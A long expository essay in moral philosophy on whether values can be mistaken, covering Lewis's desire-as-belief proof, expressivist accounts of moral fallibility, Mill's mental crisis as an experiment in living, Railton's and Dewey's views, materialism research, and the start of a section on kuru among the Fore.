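In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) avoids this difficulty by arguing that a rational person desires a thing to the extent of its expected goodness. Suppose you think that, if Ann survives, the world is equally likely to be good to degree 4 or to degree 8. Then you should desire her survival to degree 6. This calculation uses your credences about how good the world would be given that she survives. It needs no separate proposition that her survival is good, so Lewis's proof does not apply.

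Broome thought that followers of Hume and their opponents should both accept this thesis. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that it is Jeffrey's average with the possible worlds sorted by how good they are. A follower of Hume can say that people's desires determine how good a world is, and an opponent can deny it. Lewis's proof does not refute the thesis, largely because the thesis does not settle the original dispute.

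Lewis did not try to refute every view that ties desire to the good. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, explains that Lewis called one such view comparatively simple and unproblematic. On that view, all rational people want the same thing, for something objectively good to happen, and they desire anything else only as far as they expect it to come with that. This is close to what a moral realist might hope for. But in *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis* (2015), Nissan-Rozen argues that this kind of thesis can hold together with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

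### Letting the meaning of "good" shift

The proof assumes that "A is good" expresses the same proposition while the person's credences change. Hájek and Pettit suggest that it might not. The word "here" refers to a different place when the speaker moves, and "good" may work similarly. On one such theory, when Mary calls something good, she is saying that she approves of it, so her words express a different proposition when her state of mind changes. The gossip about the dean might then change what she means by "Meane's appointment would be good" in just the way needed to keep her credence at 0.5.

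Lewis anticipated this reply and called it too easy. If we may pick a new proposition for every state of mind, we can nearly always find one with the right credence, but we have no grounds for calling it the proposition that A is *objectively* good. Hájek and Pettit answer that the reply succeeds even if it is easy, and that Lewis originally set out to refute a claim about desire and belief, not about objective goodness.

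Hájek and Pettit also consider a problem about disagreement. If John says that the appointment is good and Mary says that it isn't, each seems to be reporting a personal attitude, and both reports may be true. They reply that people who assume their minds are similar can treat the difference as a sign that one of them formed an attitude badly, perhaps from poor information.

This defence makes it much harder to show that values can be mistaken. If "good" means "approved of by me", Mary's value judgment is false only when she is wrong about her own approval, and a society that approves of something terrible makes no mistake in calling it good. Another of Hájek and Pettit's suggestions lets a person be wrong about what is good, because it keeps goodness the same for everyone and makes only the *right* act depend on what the agent expects to do most good. But the belief tied to her desire would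 then be that an act is right given what she expects, and that belief could be true even when the act is terrible.

### Restricting what a person can learn

Campbell accepts Invariance but thinks the proof is unsound. He considers the claim H, that something good is the case. A rational person is certain that it would be good for H to be true and that it would not be good for H to be false. By the thesis, then, H has desirability 1 and its denial has desirability 0. Campbell derives from this and the averaging rule that C(A is good) must always equal C(H, given A). Shifting credence among cases in which Meane does not get the job cannot affect a credence conditional on his getting it. So if the thesis is true, the change in the table could never happen, and Lewis was wrong to assume that it could.

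But Lewis was trying to reduce the thesis to absurdity, and the ordinary theory of credence permits the change in the table. If the thesis rules it out, this looks like the conflict Lewis claimed to have found. Campbell also admits that Lewis had argued earlier, in his work on "if" sentences, that no proposition's credence can always match a conditional credence in this way. Campbell replies that this would be a different argument, and that it rests on disputed results.

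Williams raises a related doubt about Lewis's assumption that a rational person could learn any proposition and remain rational. It isn't obvious that such a person could learn a bare fact without changing any of their opinions about value, or that anyone could learn "either Meane gets the job or it would be good if he did" on its own.

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, show that a restriction of this kind can make the thesis consistent. They divide each possible world into a factual part and an evaluative part, and imagine a person who treats the two as independent. She applies the thesis only to factual claims and learns only facts. Learning a fact therefore never changes her credence that Meane's appointment would be good, so step 4 always holds. This excludes the gossip about the dean, which linked what happens to what would be good.

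For a person who is consistent in this way, no fact could count for or against a value. She might watch a way of life make everyone miserable without becoming any less sure that it was good. Bradley and List recognise that facts and values may be linked in people's credences, and they think defenders of the thesis should give up Invariance in those cases. That seems the better choice if people are to learn from experience that their values are mistaken.

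Changing the decision theory might also block Lewis's proof. Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest measuring desire by what an act would bring about, as causal decision theory does, rather than by what it is evidence for. Williams argues that the proof returns in two of the main versions of causal decision theory. One version avoids the proof, but he thinks following it would lead to bad choices. In some cases, you would accept a tiny chance of hell in exchange for an extra sweet.

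### What the proof leaves open

Even if Lewis's proof succeeds, it doesn't show that value judgments lack truth values. A man's belief that friendship is better than wealth can be true whether or not his desires match it. The thesis that desires are beliefs about the good also wouldn't show that anything is good, even if it were true. Bradley and Stefánsson observe that every claim of the form "A is good" might be false, as an error theorist holds. The thesis would then imply, oddly, that a rational person who knew this should desire nothing.

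The philosopher Graham Oddie, whose argument Bradley and Stefánsson discuss, imagined an ideal person who desires each thing exactly as much as she believes it to be good. If Lewis was right, she cannot keep her desires matched to her beliefs in this way while learning from evidence. People who think that value depends on desire have a similar problem, because they may want a rational person to desire things to the extent that she believes they will satisfy her.

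Lewis argued against one precise claim, that the strength of a desire equals the strength of a belief. Brentano's theory did not depend on that claim. A voter's cold desire for Meane's appointment may be correct because the appointment deserves to be wanted, even if her desire has a strength of 0.5 and her credence that the appointment would be good is 0.6.

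## Whether a person who denies moral facts can admit being wrong

A person who says "I think grass is green, but I might be mistaken" admits that grass may not be as he believes it to be. Expressivists cannot explain doubts about values this way, because on their view a value judgment expresses an attitude. Bex-Priestley (2018), in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, asks what a person admits when he says "I think stealing is wrong, but I might be mistaken." If his judgment is disapproval of stealing, it is hard to say how it could be mistaken.

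Ayer was content to say that moral sentences are neither true nor false. Later expressivists have mostly wanted to allow that people can doubt whether their own moral views are right. Most people can name a moral view they once held and now reject, and they have no reason to think they now have everything right. If expressivism made such doubts senseless, it would imply that ordinary people are confused when they have them, and they don't seem to be.

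### Blackburn's quasi-realism

In a project he called quasi-realism, the British philosopher Simon Blackburn set out to show that expressivists can sincerely say nearly everything that realists say about morality. The project relies on a modest view of truth, on which calling a statement true adds nothing to asserting it. If "torture is wrong" expresses disapproval of torture, "it is true that torture is wrong" expresses the same disapproval. "Torture would be wrong even if everyone liked it" expresses a disapproval that extends to situations in which everyone likes it. A quasi-realist can therefore speak of moral truths, and even of truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism*, the remaining difference is that the quasi-realist denies that moral facts explain anything.

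*Fallibility without Facts* (Gamester, 2021) points out that this modest view of truth does not explain how people can doubt their own moral views. On this view, a woman who disapproves of eating meat can say it is a fact that eating meat is wrong, but she is only restating her opinion. She still has no way to think that the facts may differ from what she believes.

In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Blackburn explained how he could doubt his own values. He admired information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence, and he knew that people who lack them form bad opinions. He thought it would be "unpardonably smug" to exempt himself. For him, wondering whether one of his values was mistaken meant asking whether he would give it up if he improved in these respects. He compared this to standing on one part of a boat at sea while inspecting the rest, because the standards he used to check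 his other values were also values, and he could check them in turn.

### Egan's objection

*Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (Egan 2007) granted that this account explains many ordinary doubts, but argued that it fails for stable moral beliefs, which for an expressivist are a kind of value. A value is stable if its holder would keep it through any change he would regard as an improvement. His idea of an improvement may change along the way, so *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* (Ridge 2015) specifies that he judges each change by the standards he has at the time. Someone whose value is stable in this sense has no rational way to give it up.

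Suppose a neighbour murdered Marko's father. Marko believes that a son owes his father a life in return, and he means to kill the murderer's brother. Ruth thinks this would be wrong. They agree about who did what and how many people feuds have killed. Ruth admires people who can imagine a stranger's grief, and the more vividly she imagines the brother's children, the surer she becomes. Marko admires steadiness and loyalty to the dead. He knows that an evening with those children might soften him, but he would regard that as a loss of nerve. Both values are stable if neither person's mind could ever be changed by something that person would call an improvement.

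Ruth accepts Blackburn's account. Applied to her, Egan's argument consists of three claims that cannot all be true:

1. **No Smugness:** There is no kind of moral error that other people can make but that Ruth can know in advance, without examining herself or them, that she cannot make.
2. **Fundamental Fallibility:** People's stable values can be mistaken.
3. **First-Person Immunity:** Ruth can know in advance that none of her own stable values is mistaken.

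Ruth has the same reason as Blackburn to accept No Smugness, that she is nobody special. She accepts Fundamental Fallibility because she thinks Marko's value is both stable and mistaken. When she calls it mistaken, she expresses her own outlook, so it does not matter that his outlook would never lead him to agree.

First-Person Immunity seems to follow from Blackburn's account. If one of Ruth's values is mistaken, some improvement would lead her to abandon it. No improvement would lead her to abandon a stable value, so none of her stable values can be mistaken. Egan called a stable but mistaken value a fundamental moral error. Ruth can attribute this error to Marko but never to herself.

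If Marko also accepted Blackburn's account, he would reach the same conclusion about himself. Ridge doubts that the position is even coherent once Ruth notices this, because she and Marko contradict each other, yet both have the guarantee.

The guarantee is only that if Ruth is wrong about revenge, some series of changes that she would welcome could lead her to see it. She can't conclude from this that she is right, because she doesn't know that her value is stable.

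### Attempts to avoid the guarantee

Blackburn replied in 2009 by rejecting First-Person Immunity. He said that Egan had confused changes that are improvements with changes that a person would recognize as improvements. Blackburn accepted that a value is true if no real improvement would undermine it, but denied that it is true merely because no change its holder could recognize as an improvement would undermine it. Ruth can then say that her stable value may be mistaken, because her standards may keep her from recognizing some real improvement.

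Ridge agrees that Egan conflated the two, but thinks the reply leaves the main question unanswered. Expressivists explain what a sentence means by saying what state of mind it expresses, and Blackburn had not said what state of mind Ruth is in when she thinks "I might be stably mistaken." Sebastian Köhler developed this point in 2015. For an expressivist, to call a change an improvement is to approve of it. Ruth would have to believe that no change she approves of would dislodge her value, while approving of a change that she thinks might dislodge it. Köhler, who was defending Egan's objection and rejected none of its premises, concluded that expressivists cannot escape First-Person Immunity and therefore violate No Smugness.

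Blackburn also said that replacing a false belief with a true one is always an improvement. This guarantees that any value that survives every improvement is true, but Beddor objects in *Fallibility for Expressivists* that it also makes the account circular. Ruth's thought that she might be mistaken becomes the thought that her value might not survive the removal of her mistakes.

Ridge's own reply also rejects First-Person Immunity, at least for people who are not certain that their values are stable. A man can be confident that his pen would fall if he dropped it and still allow that it might not, because he has not completely ruled out that a fairy would hold it up. Similarly, Ruth can believe that her value would survive every improvement and still allow that it might not. She may be almost sure, but not certain, that the wisest person she knows would never tell her that revenge is right.

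If Ruth were certain that no possible improvement could change her mind, the guarantee would return. Ridge says that such certainty would already make her smug, whatever theory of morality she held. Nobody should give zero credence to the possibility that nothing is good or bad, for example, since intelligent people have argued for it.

Bex-Priestley and Gamester both find a gap in this reply. Ridge has shown that Ruth can coherently think "my value is stable, and it could be mistaken," but Egan's challenge was to make sense of "it could be that my value is both stable and mistaken." The man with the pen cannot think that the pen could both fall and not fall. Bex-Priestley adds that the problem arises even if Ruth is certain of nothing. She can ask what would follow if her value were stable, and Blackburn's account, unlike realism, commits her to answering that it would be true. This objection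 succeeds against Ridge if being mistaken means failing to survive improvement.

Beddor drops that assumption. He holds that someone who says "it might be raining" expresses some credence that it is raining. Likewise, when Ruth says that she might be wrong about revenge, she expresses some credence that revenge is not wrong, and doesn't predict what a wiser version of herself would think. She can keep some of this credence even while supposing that her value would survive every improvement, so First-Person Immunity fails.

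Beddor's reply requires expressivists to explain what credence in a moral claim is. Ruth might be fairly sure that revenge is very wrong and completely sure that gossip is slightly wrong, so credence cannot just be strength of disapproval. Beddor separates confidence from degree of wrongness by appealing to attitudes such as blame. How wrong Ruth thinks an act is depends on how severe the blame is, and how sure she is depends on how firmly she plans to blame people who do it.

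The most direct way for an expressivist to account for moral doubt is to treat it as wavering in a plan to blame. But a person may also waver because she is tired or fond of the culprit, so the expressivist has to explain why some wavering amounts to thinking she may be wrong.

### Accepting the guarantee

Bex-Priestley accepts First-Person Immunity and rejects No Smugness. He imagines a perfectly consistent Caligula with stable and terrible values, who aims only to make others suffer. Bex-Priestley will not say that this Caligula is right, so he keeps Fundamental Fallibility. He thinks the guarantee is compatible with ordinary humility. Ruth can still doubt every value she has and learn from people who are better at moral thinking than she is. She can learn from experience that most of them are no more cut off from the truth than she is, but she cannot know this in advance.

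He also describes two ways to reject Fundamental Fallibility. One is to hope that everyone's values would converge as they improved, in which case Marko's value was never stable. The other is to make truth relative, so that Marko is right by his standards and Ruth by hers.

In *Gibbardian Humility*, Lenman (2014) treats smugness as a vice of people in conversation, with a cowardly lack of conviction as the opposite vice. Ruth avoids both if she listens to Marko as seriously as she expects him to listen to her. Lenman admits he is rather smug about the wrongness of torture, and does not think he is much at fault for it. His advice about how to argue is sensible, but it does not give Ruth a way to think that Marko might be right if their disagreement is fundamental.

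Gamester thinks Bex-Priestley is half right. If Marko is less informed or less imaginative than Ruth, she has a principled reason to think that he is open to errors that she is not. But his outlook may be no worse than hers by her own standards. Perhaps he is more consistent and she is better informed, and she has no exact way to weigh one against the other. It would then be arbitrary for her to favour her outlook just because it is hers.

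Gamester proposes that the question has no determinate answer in such cases, much as there may be no fact about whether a colour between red and orange is red. Neither Ruth nor Marko would be determinately wrong. This preserves No Smugness among people with reasonable outlooks but gives up Fundamental Fallibility for them. Ruth can still call an unreasonable person's stable values mistaken. Who counts as reasonable still depends on the outlook Ruth would have if she kept improving her own, so she keeps some of her privileged position.

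This might seem to leave too many moral questions without an answer. Gamester replies that few disagreements are likely to be fundamental, because a person can hold a view for life that more information or imagination could have changed.

### Error that nobody could find

Realists can accept all three of Egan's claims about error by others or by oneself in general, but they reject First-Person Immunity. If revenge is wrong regardless of what anyone thinks, Ruth, Marko and everyone else might believe the opposite for ever. Realists must still explain how anyone would find out that it is wrong. Lenman complains that they often rely on a poorly described power of intuition to detect moral facts.

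The American philosopher Sharon Street has sharpened the difficulty with an argument from evolution, which Lenman summarizes. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people tend to value. If it did not guide them towards mind-independent moral facts, they have no reason to think their values match those facts. Street thinks the claim that it did guide them is scientifically indefensible. She also directs the argument at quasi-realists, because they too claim that some moral truths do not depend on anyone's mind. Allan Gibbard, another leading expressivist, replied that quasi-realists should imitate only a tempered realism, which has standards for trusting moral judgments but does not fully treat them as readings of independent facts.

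Bex-Priestley sees the guarantee as an advantage. A realist has to explain why Caligula's moral faculties are at fault and not everyone else's. He argues that an expressivist cannot coherently think she is hopelessly cut off from the truth, so she does not have to answer a sceptic who suggests it. This is probably less comforting than he intends. If Ruth cannot make sense of a certain kind of error, she does not have to worry about it, but Caligula could use the same argument to dismiss the same worry.

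Gamester offers expressivists a more modest way to admit that they could be wrong for ever. Ruth can give this some credence as long as she also gives some credence to expressivism being false. If realism is true instead, even her stable values may fail to match the moral facts.

### A value that a whole society holds

Suppose that everyone in Marko's village shares his view of revenge and that the value is stable for all of them. Ruth, who lives elsewhere, can call them mistaken whether she is a realist or an expressivist. The two theories differ over what the villagers can think about themselves. A realist among them can suspect that they are all wrong and will never know it, though he can do nothing about it. A villager who accepts Blackburn's account, as Bex-Priestley interprets it, cannot suspect this. On Beddor's account he can suspect it, but the value's detection delay would still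 never end.

In practice, the villagers could not know that their value was stable. If they have feuded for three hundred years, the value has survived the changes they went through, but a stable value must survive every change they would welcome. Their grandchildren might listen to the widows of both families, think themselves wiser for it, and give up revenge. The value would then prove unstable, and even on Blackburn's account the grandchildren could say that the village had been wrong all along. If instead an army suppressed the feuds and people slowly forgot why they had cared, the change would not show that anyone had been wrong.

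Whether the widows could change anyone's mind depends on what the villagers count as an improvement. If they admire only loyalty and steadiness, and think that listening to widows makes men weak, they may hear the testimony every day without treating it as a reason to reconsider. Blackburn's list of admirable traits includes sensitivity and imagination, which would make ignoring the testimony a defect. But he listed traits that he admired, and the villagers may not admire the same ones.

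## John Stuart Mill's breakdown as a test of the values he was raised on

In the autumn of 1826, the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, aged twenty, lost interest in the cause he had lived for since he was fifteen. He took his unhappiness as a reason to reconsider what he valued, whereas Marko's villagers could dismiss the widows' testimony as weakness.

Mill's father, James, educated him on the principles of Jeremy Bentham, a legal reformer who held that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and that governments should aim at the greatest happiness of the greatest number. According to *Poetry, Pushpin and the Non-Instrumental Valuing of Nature*, Bentham thought pleasures did not differ in quality and that the link between a pleasure and its object was arbitrary. On that view, a child could in principle learn to enjoy helping strangers as readily as eating cake. An essay on Mill from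 Brookings, an American research institute, mentions that Bentham dismissed poetry as no better than push-pin, a children's game.

### The question Mill asked himself

Mill wrote in his *Autobiography* (1873) that he had wanted to be "a reformer of the world" and had identified his own happiness with this aim. He thought this happiness was secure because there would always be more progress to make. Then, in a dull mood, he asked himself whether he would feel great joy if all the changes he hoped for in institutions and opinions could happen at that moment, and he realized he would not. He had expected to find happiness in pursuing this end, and since the end no longer attracted him, he could not see how the means ever would.

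A night's sleep did not relieve Mill's depression, and neither did company or work. He kept working out of habit and even wrote speeches for a debating society, though he later remembered almost nothing of that year's debates. Music, which he had loved since childhood, had no effect. At his lowest he read all of Byron and felt worse, because Byron's heroes had worn out their pleasures as he had. He told himself he could not bear to live like this for more than a year.

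Mill explained his breakdown with the psychology his father had taught him, which held that people love or hate things because education and experience have tied pleasant or painful ideas to them. James Mill had concluded that a good education should tie pleasure to whatever benefits mankind. His son now thought that praise, blame, reward and punishment create only artificial ties, and that the habit of analysis, which his education had also given him, wears them away. A man who thinks hard about fire and heat finds that they really do go together, but if he thinks hard about why he enjoys benevolence, he may find only that his father used to praise him for it.

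Less than six months later, Mill was reading the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel and came to the passage where Marmontel, still a boy, loses his father and suddenly feels that he will take his father's place and be everything to his family. Mill wept, and was relieved that he could still feel something. He slowly began to enjoy sunshine, books and conversation again, and even working for the public good, though he had several relapses, some lasting many months.

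In 1828 Mill read Wordsworth. He had been worrying that if the reformers succeeded and everyone became free and comfortable, life might lose its pleasures, because struggle and hardship had kept them alive. He even worried that composers would run out of melodies. Wordsworth's poems gave him a quiet happiness that did not depend on struggle.

After his breakdown, Mill still thought that happiness was the goal of life, but he now believed that people reach it only by aiming at something else, such as other people's happiness or an art they pursue for its own sake. He also came to see cultivating the feelings as one of the main requirements of well-being. Before, he had cared almost exclusively about outward circumstances and training people to think and act.

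### Anderson's reading of the crisis

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991) that Mill's breakdown tested Bentham's theory of the good. An experiment in living is an attempt to live by a value, with results that count for or against it. Schliesser explains in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (2024) that Anderson treats Mill's life as the model case. Mill's father set up the experiment, and Mill could report that it had failed.

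Bentham's theory and the psychology Mill had learned implied that someone trained to take pleasure in the happiness of mankind would be delighted by the thought of mankind's complete happiness, but Mill was not. They also implied that the cure for unhappiness was more pleasure, from any source, or a stronger association between pleasure and the general good. But the usual pleasures did not help, and he could not create the association by wanting it. He was convinced that feeling sympathy with mankind would make him happy, but the conviction did not produce the feeling. The first thing that helped was a scene of bereavement, which would probably be classed as a pain in a simple count of pleasures and pains.

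Mill's revised theory explains his crisis and recovery better than the one he was raised on. If people need to cultivate their feelings, an education in analysis alone could leave him numb, and poetry could help. He also noticed that he could enjoy Wordsworth without giving up analysis, even though analysis had destroyed his earlier feelings. Under Anderson's test, a person must find a conception of the good compelling, and it must explain both the crisis and the recovery.

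Mill's breakdown is a single case, and he described it decades later, when he already believed the theory it supports. He was also numb to almost everything that winter, and wrote that vanity and ambition had dried up in him as completely as benevolence. His "no" may therefore be weak evidence about reform in particular, since a depressed man might have given the same answer about friendship. He might also have recovered without reading Marmontel or Wordsworth. Some of his friends lived by much the same principles without breaking down. Mill persuaded one of them, Roebuck, to read Wordsworth, but Roebuck loved action and struggle and preferred Byron.

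It is also unclear which value the experiment refuted. Mill never doubted that happiness is the end of life, so he kept Bentham's fundamental value and changed his beliefs about what happiness requires. Hume could call this a correction of fact. Anderson sees a deeper change, because Mill went on to argue from experience that some goods are higher than others, which Bentham had denied. The crisis supports Mill's new beliefs about what happiness requires better than it supports his ranking of goods. It showed him that poetry could do something for him that other pleasures could not, but poetry could have been indispensable to his recovery without being a higher kind of good.

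### Experiments by other people

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that other people should be free to make such trials. He wrote, in a passage quoted in Lee's *Experiments in Living*, that there should be "different experiments of living" and that people should prove the worth of different ways of life in practice, as long as they do not injure others. He thought that where custom alone decides how people live, they lack one of the main ingredients of happiness and the chief ingredient of progress. If everyone in a village lives the same way, no one there can see how another life would have turned out.

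The philosopher Ryan Muldoon extended the idea to groups. As Schliesser describes it, a group that tries a new way of living together for many years may discover reasons for it that nobody could have stated beforehand. Schliesser finds an early example in New Lanark, the Scottish mill village that Robert Owen ran at a large profit in the early nineteenth century. Owen housed his workers well, kept young children out of the mill so they could go to school, and claimed that the results proved his principles for all times and people. He did not publish his methods or data, so it is hard to tell which of his measures worked. The end of slavery was a much larger social experiment.

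The American philosopher John Dewey centred his ethics on testing value judgements by their consequences, notably in *Theory of Valuation* (1939). *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive in Dewey's Theory of Valuation* (Eames, 1961) reports that he held his theory of valuation to be a "special case" of his general method of inquiry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* explains that he distinguished valuing a thing, which may be no more than liking it and pursuing it, from judging whether to value it. For example, a woman who loves ice cream discovers that it causes her stomach aches, so she has to ask whether it is worth having. If she decides that lactose-free ice cream would be better, she is predicting that she will be content with the results of choosing it, and she can test that prediction by trying it.

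So far this covers only means, and Hume would accept it. Dewey thought the method applied to ends too, because nobody fully understands an end before knowing what it takes to achieve it and what follows from it. Suppose a walker wants to reach a lake but comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to cross it is narrow, her balance is poor, and a hungry-looking bear is on the far side. By the time she has worked this out, she no longer much wants to reach the lake. Similarly, Mill first examined reform as an end when he imagined having achieved it, after years of thinking about how to bring it about.

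### Railton's thirsty traveller

Dewey's method calls for deliberate reflection. In *Moral Realism* (1986), the American philosopher Peter Railton described how people's wants might improve without it. In his example, Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country, feels ill and wants a glass of milk. He does not know that he is dehydrated, and that milk would make him feel worse and clear fluids better. The blog series *Peter Railton's Naturalistic Reductionism* (2016) stresses that these facts hold whatever Lonnie believes or wants.

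Railton used the example to define a person's objective interest. He imagined Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with complete knowledge of his own body, mind, history and circumstances, and unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination. Something is in Lonnie's objective interest if Lonnie-Plus, supposing he were about to be in Lonnie's place, would want Lonnie to want it. Lonnie-Plus would want him to want clear fluids, so they are in Lonnie's objective interest.

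The definition refers to what Lonnie-Plus would want *for Lonnie*, because the two men need different things. For example, Lonnie may badly need a guidebook that would be useless to someone who knows everything.

Lonnie can find the right drink without meeting Lonnie-Plus or hearing the word "dehydrated". He drinks milk and feels worse. The next time he feels ill, he cannot get what he wants, so he settles for a local lime soda and feels better. After several trips, he wants clear drinks whenever he feels like this, and milk puts him off. At first he drinks soda to feel better, but eventually he simply wants it, so his wants have moved closer to his interests.

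The feedback works only under certain conditions:

- The result has to come soon. Lonnie feels the effect of the milk that day. If it harmed him only after thirty years, or harmed only his grandchildren, he would learn nothing from drinking it.
- He has to feel it. A drink that slowly weakened his bones without pain would not change what he wanted.
- He has to be able to trace it to the drink. Dewey suggested that a food might become taboo because a natural disaster happened to follow a meal of it. People felt that result keenly and blamed the wrong thing.
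- He has to try something else. If the shops had sold only milk, he might have concluded that travel made him ill.

Lonnie also suffers the effects of his own mistakes. If a servant fell ill whenever Lonnie drank milk, nothing would lead Lonnie to change what he wants. Railton, who identified morality with a social kind of rationality, thought that the discontent of people whose interests a society neglects could push it in a better direction. But this works only if those people can influence the society.

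Even when a person feels the results, he may learn the wrong lesson from the quickest ones. A smoker gets pleasure within seconds and lung disease after decades, so he learns to want cigarettes. Brentano's miser came to love money much as Lonnie came to love soda. So the process that improved Lonnie's wants can also produce a mistaken value.

Mill's case only partly meets the conditions. He lived by Bentham's principles for about five years before he felt anything was wrong, and then had to work out the cause using theories his father had taught him.

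### Feelings as evidence

A more recent proposal is that feelings of reward are evidence about one's own values. Someone tries escamoles, a Mexican dish of ant larvae, and enjoys them, so he concludes that he values them. When he learns what they are, he feels disgust and lowers his estimate of how much he values them. Then he reflects that any insect in his mouth would disgust him, whatever his values were, so the disgust is weak evidence, and he raises his estimate again. Similarly, someone who sees a wet pavement and suspects rain becomes less sure when he learns that the sprinkler was on.

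Critics object that this confuses reward with value. The diner may have learned only how ant larvae taste. A drug can give intense pleasure to someone who wishes he had never tried it, and a sadist may enjoy hurting people while believing that he must never do it. Defenders answer that reward is only evidence of value. They hold that a person's values are the consistent pattern that best accounts for his feelings of reward over time, and that drugs are well known to distort that evidence.

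This reply separates reward from value, but someone still has to decide which feelings are disturbances. One person may regard his pleasure in gambling as a fault in his reward system, while another with the same history of feelings regards it as part of who he is. More feelings of the same kind would not settle the matter. More generally, knowing what one values does not make one right to value it. A sadist may correctly infer from his pleasures that he values cruelty and still be wrong to value it.

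### Materialism and well-being

The man who prizes wealth above his friends can also look at how other people with similar values have fared. Helga Dittmar and colleagues combined 753 results from 259 independent samples in *The Relationship Between Materialism and Personal Well-Being* (2014). They measured the association between materialism and well-being as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no association. In the table, a negative number means that more materialistic people did worse.

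| What the studies compared | Correlation | Corrected for measurement error |
|---|---|---|
| Broad materialistic values and beliefs, with well-being | −0.19 | −0.24 |
| Emphasis on money alone, with well-being | −0.08 to −0.11 | −0.09 to −0.14 |
| Materialism, with risky health and consumer behaviour and poor opinions of oneself | −0.28 to −0.44 | −0.32 to −0.53 |
| Materialism, with life satisfaction and negative feelings | −0.13 to −0.15 | −0.17 to −0.18 |

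Even the corrected correlation of −0.24 is modest, since it corresponds to about 6 per cent of the variation in well-being. The strongest associations are also partly due to overlap between the measures, because compulsive buying is close to materialism itself. The association with life satisfaction is weaker. People rate their satisfaction by their own standards, so a rich man who thinks money is what counts may give himself a high score.

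A correlation does not show what causes what. Lonely or insecure people may turn to possessions for comfort, or a poor childhood may make people both anxious and eager for money. *Changes in Materialism, Changes in Psychological Well-Being* (Kasser et al., 2014) reports that when people were followed over periods of six months to twelve years, their well-being tended to improve as materialistic goals became relatively less important to them. This is better evidence, though something else, such as a happy marriage, could have caused both changes.

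Experiments come closer to showing a cause. *Materialistic Cues Make Us Miserable* (Moldes and Ku, 2020) pooled experiments that exposed people to reminders of money and luxury, and found that the reminders lowered well-being. But a short exposure in a laboratory is very different from decades of living by a value. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Side of the American Dream* (Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) found that well-being is lower when people rank goals such as wealth and fame above relationships and personal growth. This fits the man who skips his friends' weddings for a higher salary better than it fits someone who would merely like to be richer.

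If materialism does make people less happy, the feedback Railton describes ought to weaken it. But an effect this small would be very hard for one person to notice. Psychologists needed thousands of questionnaires to find the pattern. A man who buys a car enjoys it that afternoon, while his friendships fade over years, and he can blame their fading on other things.

### Whether well-being can be the judge

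All these tests treat misery as a bad result, so the rich man who accepts loneliness in exchange for wealth can read Dittmar's findings without changing his mind. Dewey's critics similarly complained that his method must assume some final end by which to judge the results. Dewey's answer resembles Blackburn's boat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted that every deliberation takes some valuings for granted, but thought that people could examine those on another occasion.

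Dewey's reply works well against people who accept the standard used in the test. Bentham's followers could hardly object to Mill's using happiness to test an education that was supposed to produce it. The reply is much weaker against Marko, who never claimed that revenge would make anyone happy. He may care about his sons, and learn something if the feud kills them, but this kind of test needs something he already values.

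Learning can also change the person who judges the results. If Lonnie-Plus knew from the inside what every possible life was like, he might have so little in common with Lonnie that his advice would seem like a stranger's. Dewey also doubted that complete information exists, because circumstances keep changing and people keep imagining new ways to live. He objected that hedonists take a person's present pleasures as given, although good and bad people enjoy different things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most current theories of informed desire make the same mistake, because they improve a person's knowledge but leave his character unchanged.

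Mill compared his mood before the crisis to that of converts to Methodism when they first feel convinced of their sin. The comparison is awkward for Anderson because a convert also has a crisis, adopts a compelling new outlook, and finds that it explains both his misery and his recovery. Many incompatible faiths might therefore pass her test.

One can answer by asking whether the earlier person would have welcomed the change. At nineteen Mill wanted to be happy and to improve the world. After his recovery he was happier, still worked for reform, and took a greater interest in the common fate of human beings. He could have seen this as an improvement by the standards he already had, without Wordsworth's. A convert who now despises everything he used to care about cannot say that his earlier self would have welcomed the change, though he may still be right. Railton's argument does not require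 complete information either, since Lonnie only has to learn enough to stop ordering milk.

The third problem is that people may not feel the misery. An adaptive preference is one that has shrunk to fit what a person is allowed or able to have. A girl whose family keeps her out of school may sincerely say that she doesn't want to read. She reports no frustration, so anyone who relies on her feelings will conclude that nothing is wrong. New Lanark has a version of this problem. Schliesser observes that Owen's villagers learned his principles from a very early age and that Owen expected them to make these their own. If they grew up contented, their schooling may have produced both their way of life and the contentment that seemed to support it.

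Besides the girl's contentment, an observer can check whether her lack of interest began when her family kept her at home, whether she hides a book under the bed, and what she hopes for her own daughter. The best evidence is what she does once she can attend school and has had time to find out what reading is like. If she then chooses to read and says she hadn't known what she was missing, her earlier contentment is weak evidence. If she tries reading and gives it up, her family still had no right to decide for her, but she may have been telling the truth about what she wanted. If she never gets the chance to attend, this evidence may not appear until her daughter or granddaughter does.

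## Harm that came decades or generations later in kuru and the Habsburg marriages

Railton's traveller learned to avoid milk because it made him feel worse the same day. The biological effects of a choice can also take decades to appear. The Fore, a people in the Eastern Highlands of Papua New Guinea, had a funeral custom that could kill a man fifty years after he took part in it as a small boy. The Habsburg kings of Spain married cousins and nieces for most of two centuries before their line ended without an heir.

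### How the Fore honoured their dead

Until the 1950s, most South Fore families ate their dead. According to *Mortuary rites of the South Fore and kuru* (Whitfield, Pako and colleagues, 2008), the Fore believed a person has five souls that leave the body at death. The soul carrying the person's good qualities travels to the land of the dead, but it cannot become an ancestor until two others join it. One of these, the *ama*, stays with the family for a time and blesses relatives who eat the body out of love. The other, the *kwela*, is the pollution of the rotting flesh and can harm the family. Women related to the dead person by marriage ate the body and so held the *kwela* safely in their wombs until a later rite released it.

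The Fore believed that a dead person became a complete ancestor only if the mourners ate everything. The women cut up the body on a bed of edible greens so that nothing would fall on the ground. They crushed and ate the bones, and sometimes ate the ashes of their bamboo cooking tubes. Some families buried their dead or left them in baskets or on platforms, but then worms or maggots would eat the body. The Fore thought it much better for people who had loved the dead person to eat it.

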